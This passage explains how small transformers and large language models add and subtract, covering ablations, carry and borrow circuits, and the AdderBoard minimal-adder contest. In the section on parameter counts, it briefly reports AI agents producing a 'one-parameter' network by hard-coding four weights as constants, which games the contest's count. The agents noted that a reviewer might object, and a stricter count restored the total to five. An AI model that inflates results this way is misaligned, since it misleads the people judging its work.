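Quirke and colleagues studied reuse by copying the weights of an accurate adder into a new network and training that network on both operations. In a typical six-digit experiment, the adder had two layers with three heads each, and the new network had three layers with four heads each. The copied weights filled the first three heads and the MLPs of the first two layers. The researchers chose the first layers over the last because they expected this to encourage reuse. They then trained the whole network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition, with extra examples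 of long borrows and long carries.

They also tried to preserve the adder by copying its weights back in every 100 training steps. Such a network would have been easier to interpret, because the original map of the adder would still have applied. But it was harder to train. One six-digit network had only its attention heads restored, and another had its MLPs restored as well:

| Weights restored every 100 steps | Addition failures per million | Subtraction failures per million |
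|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 3 | 8 |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 17 | 3,120 |

The researchers concluded that restoring the weights left the network too little freedom to learn new algorithms. The MLPs seem to matter most, since the network with restored heads still got fewer than ten questions in a million wrong on each operation in the table. That makes sense if the heads mainly fetch digits, which both operations need, while the MLPs have to turn the same digits into differences instead of sums.

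There is only one run of each kind, though. The copied weights were also restored every 100 steps rather than frozen, so they drifted between resets and the rest of the network kept adapting to values that were about to be overwritten. A network whose copied weights never moved might have done better.

### How many nodes the two operations share

For a sample network without restored weights, Quirke and colleagues ablated each node and recorded which kinds of question it affected. The network used 96 nodes, of which 48 came from the adder. Subtracting the inserted nodes from the totals gives the figures for the rest:

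| Question type | Inserted nodes in use (of 48) | Other nodes in use (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 29 | 24 |

Inserted nodes serve an average of 2.3 of the three question types, compared with 1.5 for the other nodes. A map of the network shows 39 of the 48 inserted nodes serving at least two types, though it counts 98 nodes in use instead of 96. If the two counts are close enough for these figures to be combined, between 24 and 29 inserted nodes serve all three types. Training also changed the adder, and six of its nodes no longer matter for addition.

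These numbers show that the same locations in the network matter for both operations, but the locations may do different computations for each. Some of this sharing is expected. The network has to bring $D_2$ and $D'_2$ together to find $A_2$ whether it adds or subtracts, so a head that already fetches this pair for addition is also useful for subtraction.

### One node, three results

In the six-digit mixed network that the researchers mapped, heads 1 and 2 in the first layer fetch the digit pair for each answer digit, as in their six-digit adder. At position 18, for example, where the network predicts $A_2$, they attend to column 2. The map assigns them the subtasks SA, MD and ND. For the digits 7 and 3, SA gives 0, MD gives 4 and ND gives 6.

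All three subtasks sort the 100 possible digit pairs into ten results. In an earlier version of the paper, Quirke and colleagues proposed that a node performing all three subtasks puts all three results into the residual stream, and that a later part of the network picks the right one. They call such a node polysemantic because it performs several subtasks.

The architecture partly forces this. A first-layer head at position 18 can read only the original tokens, so unless it attends to the operator or the sign, it has to pass on much the same information for 7+3 as for 7−3. As in the one-layer adder, the head only has to pass on both digits in a form from which an MLP can compute the three results. MD and ND carry the same information, since $ND_n = (-MD_n) \bmod 10$.

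Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of the digits. A head that gives both digits equal weight can't distinguish 7−3 from 3−7. An inserted head that worked this way would have to start treating the two digits differently, or another head would have to supply their order. This is a plausible reason for some of the changes during training. It may also explain how the network with restored heads was able to subtract, because the heads that didn't come from the adder could still supply the order.

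### Reading the operator and the sign

To turn the shared digit information into the right answer digit, the network needs to know which type of question it has. Two tokens are enough to tell:

| Operator in the question | Sign in the answer | Digit result | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | SA | add the carry |
| − | + | MD | subtract the borrow |
| − | − | ND | subtract the reverse borrow |

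Quirke and colleagues found heads that attend to both tokens while the network writes the answer. The last part of their map shows how regular the arrangement is:

| Position | Digit predicted | Head 0 | Heads 1 and 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $A_5$ | carry from column 4 | SA, MD and ND for column 5 | operator and sign |
| 16 | $A_4$ | carry from column 3 | the same for column 4 | operator and sign |
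| 17 | $A_3$ | carry and reverse borrow from column 2 | the same for column 3 | operator and sign |
| 18 | $A_2$ | carry and both borrows from column 1 | the same for column 2 | operator and sign |
| 19 | $A_1$ | carry and both borrows from column 0 | the same for column 1 | operator and sign |
| 20 | $A_0$ | operator and sign | the same for column 0 | operator and sign |

This table shows simple carries and borrows, which one column produces by itself. In the published map, MB and NB stand for borrows, as in the earlier version of the paper, and MT stands for the three-way status that is called MB in the current definitions.

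Head 3 is new, since the adder had only three heads per layer. It fetches the information that distinguishes addition from subtraction, while the heads from the adder still fetch digits, so the old and new heads have quite separate roles here.

At the equals sign, the network has to compare the two numbers to determine the sign of the answer, and the result is available only in a late layer. Once the network has written the sign, every later position can read the result from that token, even in its first layer. This requires the network to resolve the longest borrow by the equals sign. In addition problems the sign is always plus, so the network can resolve the longest carries one position later.

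Accordingly, the map shows three-way borrow statuses for columns 0 to 4 by that position. It doesn't list one for column 5, possibly because both digits of that column have arrived by position 7 and the published table starts at position 9.

The earlier version of the paper also describes a simpler way to determine the sign, using a label for each column that is 1 if the first number's digit is greater and 0 otherwise. The formula moves on to the next column whenever the label is 0, which fails for 199−329. The hundreds label is 0 because 1 is not greater than 3, but the tens label is 1 because 9 is greater than 2, so the formula wrongly makes the answer positive. A column-by-column comparison needs a third value to distinguish "equal" from "smaller".

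The mixed networks also depend on a node at position 0, where only the first digit of the question has arrived. Quirke and colleagues interpret it as a rule of thumb, because a first digit of 8 or 9 makes a positive answer more likely. For random numbers, the probability of a plus sign is 95% after a 9 and 85% after an 8. But some mixed networks make almost no errors, so such a guess can't often decide the sign. The node may instead prepare the first digit for an exact comparison with $D'_5$, which a second-layer head could complete later.

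### How the network selects a result

If the network computes three results in parallel and uses the operator and sign to select one, a single direction in its activation space might control the selection. One test is to push the activations along this direction during a subtraction, which should make the network add.

Quirke and colleagues copied the full state from an addition question into a subtraction question in a six-digit mixed network, and the network wrote the addition digit in 96% of cases. No single direction had this effect. They conclude that selection is spread over many dimensions, and that addition and subtraction share a combiner, the late MLP that produces the answer digit.

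The first half of the test is easier to pass because a full state contains the digit sum and the carry as well as the question type, so copying it may give the combiner most of the finished addition. Passing still shows that the same combiner can produce either kind of answer, depending on the state it receives. The failure of single directions is more informative because it is evidence against a simple switch. The earlier account, in which a few heads signal the question type and an MLP selects one of three precomputed results, is therefore too simple, although the heads may still start the process.

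Carries and borrows are less closely related than the subtask definitions suggest. In subtraction, an incoming borrow changes the state in much the same direction whether the answer is positive or negative. This direction is nearly orthogonal to the one for the addition carry.

The result is evidence against the hardware trick. If the network subtracted by adding $9-d$, an incoming borrow would mean the absence of a carry, and the two directions would be opposite instead of orthogonal. Orthogonality itself is unremarkable, since two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to orthogonal. The network seems to have learned a separate signal for borrows, which it uses for both types of subtraction. Having separate signals also keeps the combiner's input unambiguous, because a carry has to turn a 5 into a 6 and a borrow has to turn it into a 4.

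The experiments suggest that subtraction uses the same heads as addition to fetch the digits and the same MLP to write the answer, but that information about neighbouring columns passes between them in a different form.

### The missing borrow heads

The map of the mixed networks was incomplete. When Quirke and colleagues ablated every unmapped node in a six-digit and an eight-digit mixed network, as they had done with the five-digit adder, subtraction accuracy collapsed.

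To find the missing parts, the researchers restored groups of unmapped nodes, examined what the heads' weights would write into the residual stream, and swapped the outputs of whole groups between questions. The important nodes were last-layer heads that deliver borrows to the combiner. Restoring about ten of them brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 0.94.

The original search missed these heads because it ablated one node at a time, and several heads deliver the same borrow. Carries have the same redundancy, but subtraction has two sets of borrows, one for each sign, so the search may have had more heads to miss. Their absence also fits the published table, which lists only first-layer heads and shows no borrow at the positions that predict $A_5$ and $A_4$.

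The repair is incomplete, since an accuracy of 0.94 means 6% of questions are still answered wrongly. The researchers looked for these heads after the map had failed, so the recovery doesn't test the map independently. They rate their confidence as medium in the borrow-delivery result and medium-high in the selection result.

### Whether starting from an adder helps

The copied weights made reuse easier to study, but there is little sign that they made the finished networks better. At each length from 5 to 11 digits, at least one network started from an adder and at least one from random weights. The networks that started from random weights reached the accuracy threshold on both operations at four lengths (5, 6, 7 and 8 digits), and those that started from an adder also reached it at four (6, 7, 9 and 10).

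Starting from an adder doesn't guarantee that a network will still add well after training. The 11-digit network initialized this way failed on 11,066 additions in a million, while the 11-digit network trained only on addition failed on 2. The copied circuit can evidently deteriorate when four fifths of the training is devoted to subtraction.

The copied weights also did not make the networks more compact. Among six-digit networks with three layers and four heads, the one trained from scratch used 80 nodes, and the three that started from an adder's weights used between 89 and 108.

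Networks trained only on subtraction did worst, with five of the seven missing the threshold. Quirke and colleagues conclude that subtraction is harder to learn in isolation. These networks also used many more heads than adders of the same length: 57 compared with 22 or 30 for five digits, and 101 compared with 44 for ten. The two that met the threshold, at six and eight digits, used fewer heads than the inaccurate networks of the same length, so a higher count may partly reflect a less orderly method.

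The comparison with mixed networks is not quite fair, because all the subtraction-only networks had two layers with three heads, and the mixed networks trained from scratch had three layers with four. Two networks that started from an adder had the smaller shape, which allows a closer comparison:

| Digits | Subtraction only, failures per million | Started from an adder, subtraction failures per million |
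|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,689 | 52 |
| 6 | 2 and 3,889 | 5 |

The amount of subtraction training was also similar, at 30,000 batches for the first group and about 32,000 for the second. This comparison is the best evidence that learning addition first helps with subtraction, but it includes only a handful of runs, and results depend heavily on the random seed.

### A two-digit network that swaps the numbers

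A much smaller subtraction network is an independent example of a model that also has to determine the sign first. It has one layer with four heads and 512 MLP neurons, and each number from 0 to 99 is a single token. Given a question such as 46−16=, it outputs the sign and then the size of the difference as one more token. Its input isn't split into digits, so it has no columns or borrows.

The model gets the sign right for 98.5% of questions. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 270 receive an input that changes roughly in proportion to $a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers in the question. The MLP's nonlinear function replaces negative values with zero, and together these neurons produce a signal that stays flat while $a \ge b$ and grows steadily as $b$ rises above $a$. This signal raises the score for minus and lowers the score for plus. Setting the 270 neurons to zero cuts the accuracy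 to 12.7%, while setting the other 242 to zero makes almost no difference.

With the information about both numbers removed, the network defaults to a plus sign every time, which is correct for the 50.5% of questions with a positive or zero answer. A gradual signal that has to overcome this default should fail mostly when $b$ is only slightly larger than $a$, as in 45−46. A column-by-column comparison doesn't have this weakness, because a difference of 1 in the units determines the sign as clearly as a difference in the highest column.

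After the sign, the network effectively swaps the numbers if $b$ is larger. One head attends to the larger number and another to the smaller. After a plus sign, the first head attends to $a$ and the second to $b$, and after a minus sign they switch. Replacing their attention with an exact version of this rule and removing the other two heads slightly lowered the loss, from 0.0181 to 0.0168. The network can therefore always subtract the smaller number from the larger, and does not need to compute the reverse difference separately.

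The multi-digit networks can't easily use this method. A head's query comes from the position where the network is working, and in the two-digit network that position holds the sign. In a longer answer, this is true only for the first digit after the sign. Later positions hold other answer digits, so a first-layer head there can't use the sign to choose which number to attend to. A separate head has to fetch the sign first, as head 3 does in the six-digit mixed network.

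To find the size of the difference, the two-digit network uses waves, much like the network that Nanda and Lieberum studied on modular addition. When $a \ge b$, the input to a typical neuron is close to

$$m(a-b) + c + A_1\cos(\omega a + \phi_1) + A_2\cos(\omega b + \phi_2),$$

with one of three main frequencies for each neuron, and the two numbers change places when $b > a$. Putting these formulas in place of the real inputs left the accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.92% instead of 99.94%.

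The next step is less certain. The MLP's nonlinear function should produce products of the two waves, and

$$2\cos x \cos y = \cos(x-y) + \cos(x+y),$$

so the products contain a part that depends only on $a-b$, provided that the parts depending on $a+b$ cancel. Approximating the neurons' outputs in this way reduced accuracy to 19.79%. It rose to 98.79% when the product term was made $2\pi$ times larger, a correction with no derivation behind it.

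## The smallest transformers that add

Quirke and colleagues' adders have about 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which is far more than addition needs. In 2026 Papailiopoulos started AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. The smallest trained network so far has 57 parameters, and the smallest with weights set by design has 5. Networks this small are simple enough to follow almost number by number, and some of them handle carries very differently from the circuit in Quirke and colleagues' models.

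### The rules of AdderBoard

The contest grew out of a test in which Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to each train the smallest transformer they could to add ten-digit numbers. Anthropic's Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644.

An entry must contain at least one self-attention layer and write its answer one token at a time. The code around the network must be generic. The rules forbid a Python loop that pairs up digits or passes a carry from one step to the next, because the loop would be doing the addition itself. Contestants can choose the input format, including the order of the digits, as long as it is fixed and doesn't encode the answer.

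The test has 10,000 random sums and ten edge cases, which include the longest possible carry chains. An entry qualifies with at least 99% accuracy, which it can reach without handling long carries. A network that could pass a carry through at most two columns that sum to 9 would fail on about 0.3% of random ten-digit sums, so it would qualify even if it got every edge case wrong. A set of 10,000 random sums has only about a one in five chance of containing a carry that passes through five or more such columns, so for a trained network, almost all the evidence on long cascades comes from the edge cases.

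AdderBoard ranks trained and hand-coded networks separately. Trained networks must get their weights from a general learning algorithm. Hand-coded weights prove that an architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find them. In April 2026 the board's smallest trained network had 62 parameters and its smallest hand-coded one had 10. The board still listed an older, 67-parameter version of MicroAdder, a trained network that now has 57.

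### Reading the carry from the last written digit

If a network writes the units first, it can work out each carry from the digit it has just written. Let $S_n = D_n + D'_n$ be the sum of the digits in column $n$. The answer digit is this sum plus the incoming carry, minus 10 if the column sends a carry out:

$$A_n = S_n + SV_{n-1} - 10\,SV_n.$$

Rearranging this for the previous column gives

$$S_{n-1} - A_{n-1} = 10\,SV_{n-1} - SV_{n-2}.$$

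The right-hand side is 10 or 9 if column $n-1$ produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it didn't, so any threshold between 0 and 9 separates the two cases.

For 555+448, the steps are:

| Digit to write | Previous column's sum minus its written digit | Carry | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_0$ | none | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| $A_1$ | 13−3 = 10 | 1 | 9+1 = 10 | 0 |
| $A_2$ | 9−0 = 9 | 1 | 9+1 = 10 | 0 |
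| $A_3$ | 9−0 = 9 | 1 | 0+1 = 1 | 1 |

The network writes 3001, which is 1003 with the units first. In 555+444, each column sums to 9 and the network writes 9, so every difference is 0 and there are no carries.

As in Cho and colleagues' one-layer network, a column that sums to 9 needs no special treatment, because its written digit already shows whether a carry came through. The cascade advances one column with each digit written, as it does on paper, so one layer is enough for numbers of any length.

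The same trick doesn't work when the highest digit is written first. The digit written just before $A_n$ is then $A_{n+1}$, which reveals only the carry *out of* column $n$, whereas $A_n$ depends on the carry *into* it.

### An adder with five parameters

*Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) describes a one-layer, two-head transformer with output feedback and only five parameters. An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed it from the contest's rules in eight minutes for $1.05, and chose the weights itself. The network got all 10,010 test sums right with each of three random seeds.

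Its input is the first number's ten digits, a zero, the second number's ten digits and another zero, with each number written units first, and the answer follows. Digits of the same place value are therefore 11 tokens apart, so a position code that repeats every 11 tokens gives $D_n$, $D'_n$ and $A_n$ the same label.

When the network is about to write $A_n$, one head looks for the next label and finds $D_n$ and $D'_n$. The other looks for the label of the current token, which is $A_{n-1}$, and finds that digit together with $D_{n-1}$ and $D'_{n-1}$. From these the network gets

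$$\frac{S_{n-1} - A_{n-1}}{3}.$$

An attention average can only add the three digits, so the minus sign has to come from somewhere else. Subtracting two thirds of the current token would supply it. The result is at least 3 if there is a carry and at most 0 if there isn't, and the threshold is 1.5, halfway between. A steep gate turns the result into a carry $c$ of 0 or 1, and each possible digit $k$ then gets the score

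$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{10}\,(S_n + c - k)\right).$$

The cosine repeats every ten, so the last digit of $S_n + c$ always gets the highest score. For example, if $S_n + c = 13$, then $k = 3$ gives $\cos 2\pi = 1$.

The five parameters are the factor $2\pi/10$, the sharpness of the attention, the steepness of the gate, its threshold, and a factor of 2 that turns the average of the current pair back into a sum. The 11-token period, the two heads' offsets and the cosine aren't counted because they are part of the architecture.

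### Holding the whole sum as one number

A transformer can also add without working out any carries. Litzenberger (2026), in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, describes a hand-coded, two-layer design with 36 parameters that writes the highest digit first. At each step it holds everything that remains to be written as a single number:

$$R_n = x + y - \sum_{i>n} A_i\,10^i,$$

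where $x$ and $y$ are the numbers being added.

To build this number, the network must multiply each digit by its power of ten. It gets the powers from ALiBi, a form of attention that lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance. Attention weights depend on the exponentials of the scores, so lowering the score by $\ln 10$ for each token of distance makes the weight fall tenfold. A first-layer head attends to the start marker, the plus sign and the equals sign. To the right of each marker, the head's output shrinks by a factor of ten at each digit, as place values do, and it returns to full size at the next marker, 11 tokens later. After the equals sign the output is negative, so the digits already written are subtracted from the total.

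Ordinary attention would not work here because its weights always sum to 1, so a lone marker would keep its full weight at any distance. Litzenberger therefore adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, and lowers the scores by 30. This makes the weights so small that they are almost exactly proportional to the exponentials of the scores.

The second layer gives equal weight to every position, which produces an average instead of a sum. The network scales its candidate digits down by the same factor, so the comparison still works. It chooses the digit $k$ with the highest value of

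$$-\left|R_n - (k + \tfrac12)\,10^n\right|.$$

For 555+448, the remaining number starts at 1003. In the thousands column, 1003 is 503 away from the target for 0, which is 500, and 497 away from the target for 1, which is 1500. The network therefore writes 1, leaving 3, and then writes 0, 0 and 3. For 555+444, the total of 999 is closer to 500, so the first digit is 0. The units column needs a separate rule because a remainder of 3 is equally far from 2.5 and 3.5, and the network rounds up in that case.

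This is a working version of the weighted total that a network could compare with a threshold instead of giving each column a carry status. As expected, it needs high numerical precision. The network has to hold 11 digits in one value to tell 9,999,999,999 from 10,000,000,000, which is too many for 32-bit numbers, so Litzenberger uses double precision. Litzenberger doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn the design, partly because almost nobody trains in double precision and partly because the enormous scores would make training unstable.

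A model can learn something similar over a short range. Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, replaced attention with short convolutions, which combine a fixed number of neighbouring columns. After training, the first block's weights on three successive columns were roughly in the ratio 1:10:100, and the two digits in each column had nearly equal weights. Liu estimates that perfect weights over three columns would give 99.5% accuracy. This looks like per-digit accuracy, since a three-column window should get about 3.6% of whole ten-digit sums wrong. The trained network has two such blocks, so it can use information from more than three columns.

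### Inside MicroAdder

Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, trained a one-layer network with one attention head and 57 parameters. It writes the units digit first and answered all 10,010 test sums correctly. Zarechnev built it with Claude by shrinking a 242-parameter network in twelve steps, often guided by signs in the trained weights that some parameters were redundant.

| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
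| Digit vectors | 3 |
| Learned position codes for the equals sign and the answer's top digit | 6 |
| Queries and keys, including the rotation between them | 13 |
| Attention output | 10 |
| First layer of the MLP | 10 |
| One matrix used for the values, the MLP's second layer and the final scores | 10 |
| Normalisation | 5 |

Each position has a vector of five numbers, two for the digit and three for its place. The ten digits lie on an arc of 69.3°, about 7.7° apart, so three parameters describe them all: the radius, the starting angle and the step. If digit $d$ has the angle $\theta + d\delta$ on a circle of radius $r$, then adding the vectors for $a$ and $b$ gives a vector with

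$$\text{angle } \theta + \frac{(a+b)\,\delta}{2}, \qquad \text{length } 2r\cos\frac{(a-b)\,\delta}{2}.$$

Because the angle depends only on the total, the vectors for 2+1 and 3+0 point the same way, and the one for 3+0 is only 2% shorter. This largely removes the difference between them that Kruthoff's networks have to correct. The worst case is 9+0, whose vector is about 18% shorter than that of 5+4.

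Attention depends only on position, because the queries and keys are computed from the three place numbers alone. $D_n$, $D'_n$ and $A_n$ share a position code, much as in Cho and colleagues' networks, but here the code is a fixed spiral with no learned parameters. The queries and keys also share a matrix, which on its own would make the attention score between any two positions the same in both directions. A learned rotation of 28° breaks this symmetry, so the head can favour the column on one side.

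The MLP has two hidden units, which Zarechnev describes as carry detectors. With only one, the network got about 60% of tokens right. The network has to determine two things for each column, whether a carry comes in and whether the total passes 9, but the failure with one unit doesn't show that each unit handles one of them.

### How MicroAdder carries

Zarechnev gives two accounts of how MicroAdder handles carries. In the introduction to the write-up, Zarechnev describes a lookahead circuit that predicts carries from the input digits, because the network can't use answer digits it hasn't written yet. In a later passage, Zarechnev writes that once the network has to reuse its weights, it performs "autoregressive carry propagation", which means carrying through the answer digits already written.

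The argument for lookahead doesn't hold when the network writes the units digit first. By the time it writes $A_n$, it has written every lower digit, and $A_{n-1}$ is the current token, so the skip connection passes it to the MLP without attention.

The attention output is a tighter constraint. Zarechnev compressed it to rank 1, which means that the head can pass on only one number at each step. Output feedback can manage with that. Suppose that the head gives the current column ten times as much weight as the previous one, and the MLP subtracts a tenth of the written digit. The result is

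$$S_n + \frac{S_{n-1} - A_{n-1}}{10} = S_n + SV_{n-1} - \frac{SV_{n-2}}{10},$$

which is the column's total with its carry included, at most 0.1 too low. For the hundreds in 555+448, it gives 9 + 0.9 = 9.9, where the true total is 10.

Pure lookahead would have to pack all the lower columns into the same number. Their weights would shrink about tenfold per column, as in Litzenberger's design, and 32-bit numbers would not be precise enough for a carry across all ten columns. AdderBoard lists 64-bit arithmetic for two hand-coded entries but not for MicroAdder. Since MicroAdder passes the edge cases with the longest chains, it very probably uses the written digits, at least for long cascades. It could still combine them with some lookahead over nearby columns.

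A researcher could test this by replacing the 0 with a 9 after the network has written 3 and 0 for 555+448, then letting it continue. A network that relies on feedback would subtract the digit sum, 5+4 = 9, from the written 9, get 0, and therefore carry nothing and write 9 for the hundreds, while a network that looks ahead would still write 0.

### Training a network this small

Training MicroAdder took about five minutes on one GPU, but finding a procedure that worked reliably took much longer. Like Quirke and colleagues, Zarechnev had to make long carries more common in the training data. At first 80% of the examples were rich in carries, and this share fell steadily to zero on a fixed schedule.

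An earlier version used a share of 30% and removed the extra carries whenever accuracy was high. At higher shares, this rule made training oscillate. When accuracy rose, the rule removed the extra carries, accuracy fell, and the rule restored them. Only about one random seed in ten succeeded under the old procedure, with a 75-parameter network. All three seeds succeeded under the new one, with a 74-parameter network. The difference is large, though three runs are few.

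The small size also changed which simplifications worked. Sharing one set of normalisation weights failed in a 170-parameter version with six-number vectors but worked in the five-number versions. The matrix that is now used in three roles is also surprising, because two of the matrices it replaced had a cosine similarity of −0.30 in the trained network, where 1 would mean the same direction. Training with a shared matrix led to a different solution that worked equally well.

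### The gap between designed and trained networks

Zarechnev puts the minimum for a designed network at 36 to 40 parameters, and concludes that a trained network needs only 1.43 times as many. The ratio rises to 5.7 when the comparison is with AdderBoard's 10-parameter design, and to 11.4 with the five-parameter design.

The totals behind these ratios depend on what is counted as a parameter, so none of the ratios cleanly measures how many extra parameters learning requires. Litzenberger's design has 95 non-zero weights, and the figure of 36 leaves out those that only copy a value. In the code for *TinyAdder*, Litzenberger gets a later version down to 9 by counting each distinct number once, and admits that this pushes the rules. AdderBoard counts shared weights once and doesn't count fixed position codes. The similar contest in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* also counts frozen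 parameters and most stored constants. MicroAdder has ten frozen position values that AdderBoard doesn't count.

In the session after the five-parameter design, the agents in Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's project produced a "one-parameter" network in two and a half minutes by writing the other four weights into the code as constants. The calculation was unchanged, and the agents themselves pointed out that a reviewer might object. A stricter counter put the total back at five.

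Some of the gap is real, though, because a designer can set an exact threshold or a steep gate directly, whereas training has to reach it through gradual changes that each reduce the loss. Zarechnev attributes part of MicroAdder's extra size to softer carry thresholds, which take more parameters to approximate.

### How digit order changes the circuit

MicroAdder has one layer and one head, yet it handles cascades that Quirke and colleagues' one-layer network could not, even with three heads and far more parameters. Writing the units first removes the difficulty, because each written digit stores the result of the cascade so far.

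| Method | Digit order | How it handles a cascade | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining three-way statuses | needed when the highest digit comes first and columns are handled separately | resolves it before writing the digit | layers and heads |
| Output feedback | units first | passes it on through the written digits | errors in earlier digits |
| Running sum | highest first in Litzenberger's design | never represents it | numerical precision |

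The order in which a network writes its digits doesn't by itself determine how it carries. Litzenberger's design and Quirke and colleagues' networks both write the highest digit first but carry in entirely different ways. A units-first network could also look ahead, although using feedback is easier. The findings about three-way statuses may therefore not extend to units-first adders, which don't need an "undecided" label and might show no trace of one.

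All three methods give the same answers, so researchers can't distinguish them by accuracy, but they can by changing a digit the network has already written. Suppose a highest-first network has written the 1 of 1003 and a researcher changes it to 0. A network that combines column statuses should still write 0 for the hundreds. In Litzenberger's design, the full 1003 would remain to be written, and the nearest target in the hundreds column is 950, so the next digit would be 9.

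## Whether large language models contain the same circuit

Quirke and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch on arithmetic and do not claim that large language models use the same circuit. A language model learns mainly from ordinary text, where long cascades are rare and a wrong digit adds very little to the total loss. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models show no systematic carrying because their training data never required it. Studies of these models have found attention heads that retrieve numbers and neurons that handle particular digits, but much less evidence of the small networks' method for carrying.

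### Staircases in three 7B models

Kruthoff made an early attempt in 2024 with Alpaca, Zephyr and Llemma, three models of about seven billion parameters each. Llemma was trained for mathematics. He gave them 1,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, searched their attention patterns for full or partial staircases, and ablated pairs of the heads in which staircases appeared most often.

| Model | Accuracy | Heads with staircases | Accuracy without the most important pair |
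|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.33 | 164 | 0.17 |
| Llemma 7B | 0.87 | 190 | 0.30 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.85 | 239 | 0.34 or 0.35 (two different pairs) |

The ablated models still answered in the usual format, so the ablations did not disable them entirely. However, Kruthoff tried pairs until he found one that lowered accuracy, and he reports no comparison with random pairs. Another experiment suggests that most heads would have had little effect. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, a 2024 paper, describes zeroing each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-7B in turn. Accuracy on two-digit arithmetic fell by 2% or less for 976 of them, but zeroing one head cut accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%.

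These results show that a few heads matter a great deal for addition, and the staircases suggest that these heads fetch digits. Any method that works digit by digit needs such heads, so finding them is little evidence of how a model carries. Kruthoff's only evidence about carrying came from PCA plots. In Llemma, the points clustered by column sum in some layers and by whether the column needed a carry in others, much as in his two-layer networks. The change was clearest at the third answer digit in layer 25. He called the evidence suggestive and thought that at most a partial version of the circuit was likely.

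### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that language models use a simpler rule than the small networks. Under this rule, the model writes each digit by adding that column's digits and checking only the next column to the right for a carry. If the next column sums to 9, the choice between a carry and no carry is random. Quirke and Barez's one-layer circuit uses one more column, so it can resolve a carry that passes through a single column summing to 9.

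The researchers tested the rule on three-digit sums, with 100 questions of each type. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B both write one digit per token, from left to right. The table shows how often the models got the whole answer right.

| Type of question | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124=355 | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236+125=361 | 100% | 99% |
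| Carry starts in the tens | 252+163=415 | 100% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry from the units | 246+155=401 | 77% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256+142=398 | 71% | 80% |

The errors are concentrated where the rule predicts, but the models are more accurate than they would be if they followed it strictly. A model that ignored the units could not tell the last two types apart, so it would add a carry equally often in both. Its two accuracies could then total no more than 100%, apart from sampling error. The totals are 148% for Mistral and 174% for Gemma, so both models must use some information about the units.

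Overall accuracy supports the same conclusion. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the hundreds digit right 97.4% of the time, but this treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, produced by 10 of the 100 digit pairs, so the correct figure is about 95%. Gemma 2 9B reached 98.8% without an example in the prompt.

The researchers also trained probes to predict, when the model writes the hundreds digit, what the final units digit will be. In Mistral and Gemma, these probes were right less than 24% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models disregard the units, but it is also compatible with full knowledge of the carry. The units affect the hundreds digit only through their carry, and someone who knew only whether there was a carry could guess the units digit correctly just 19% of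 the time, by choosing 0 after a carry and 9 otherwise.

The rule works better as a rough guide to where models fail. With more numbers to add, carries can be larger than 1 and more column sums leave the carry uncertain, including 30% of random columns when there are four numbers. When Baeumel and colleagues increased the count from two numbers to eleven, accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as predicted, though it fell further short of the prediction on the longest sums. Llama 3, which writes three digits per token, showed the same weakness on six-digit sums. It often got the thousands digit wrong when a carry from the tens had to pass through the hundreds, and so did the 70-billion-parameter version.

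### A carry with a blurred threshold

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation that allows for partial knowledge of distant columns. They propose that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential". If $r_i$ is the sum of the digits in column $i$, the potential for column $n$ is

$$\Phi_n = \frac{r_{n-1}}{10} + \frac{r_{n-2}}{100} + \cdots + \frac{r_0}{10^n},$$

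and the true carry is $\Phi_n$ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 246+155, the potential is 0.9+0.11=1.01, so the carry is 1. For 256+142 it is 0.98, so the carry is 0. A small error in the estimate would change either result. The easier examples have potentials of 0.55, 0.61 and 1.15, which leave more room for error.

Wen and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model's off-by-one errors were most common when the potential was close to a whole number and rarest when it was about halfway between two whole numbers. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 reproduced the pattern fairly well ($R^2 = 0.80$).

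With the same noise level, accuracy on three-digit sums whose tens digits sum to 9 would be about 69% when the tens receive a carry and 76% when they don't. Mistral scored 77% and 71%, respectively. The noise estimate comes from a different model and task, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, a blurred threshold explains these results better than a strict limit of one column.

This method is closer to the weighted total in Litzenberger's hand-coded network than to the three-way statuses of Quirke and colleagues. The method is least reliable when a distant column determines the carry.

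The causal evidence is weaker than the evidence from the error pattern. In Qwen3-4B's last layer, Wen and colleagues moved the model's state from a cluster with carry 1 and output 4 towards a cluster with carry 2 and output 5. The output changed from 4 to 5, and states near the boundary needed a smaller move. But the two clusters differ in their output digit as well as their carry, so moving the state from one to the other would probably change the output even if the model had no separate carry signal at that point. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the full circuit.

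They also used probes to correct the model's answers by combining a decoded column sum with a decoded carry. Supplying the true carry raised this method's accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. This suggests that the model represents column sums more reliably than carries.

### Separate neurons and shared heads

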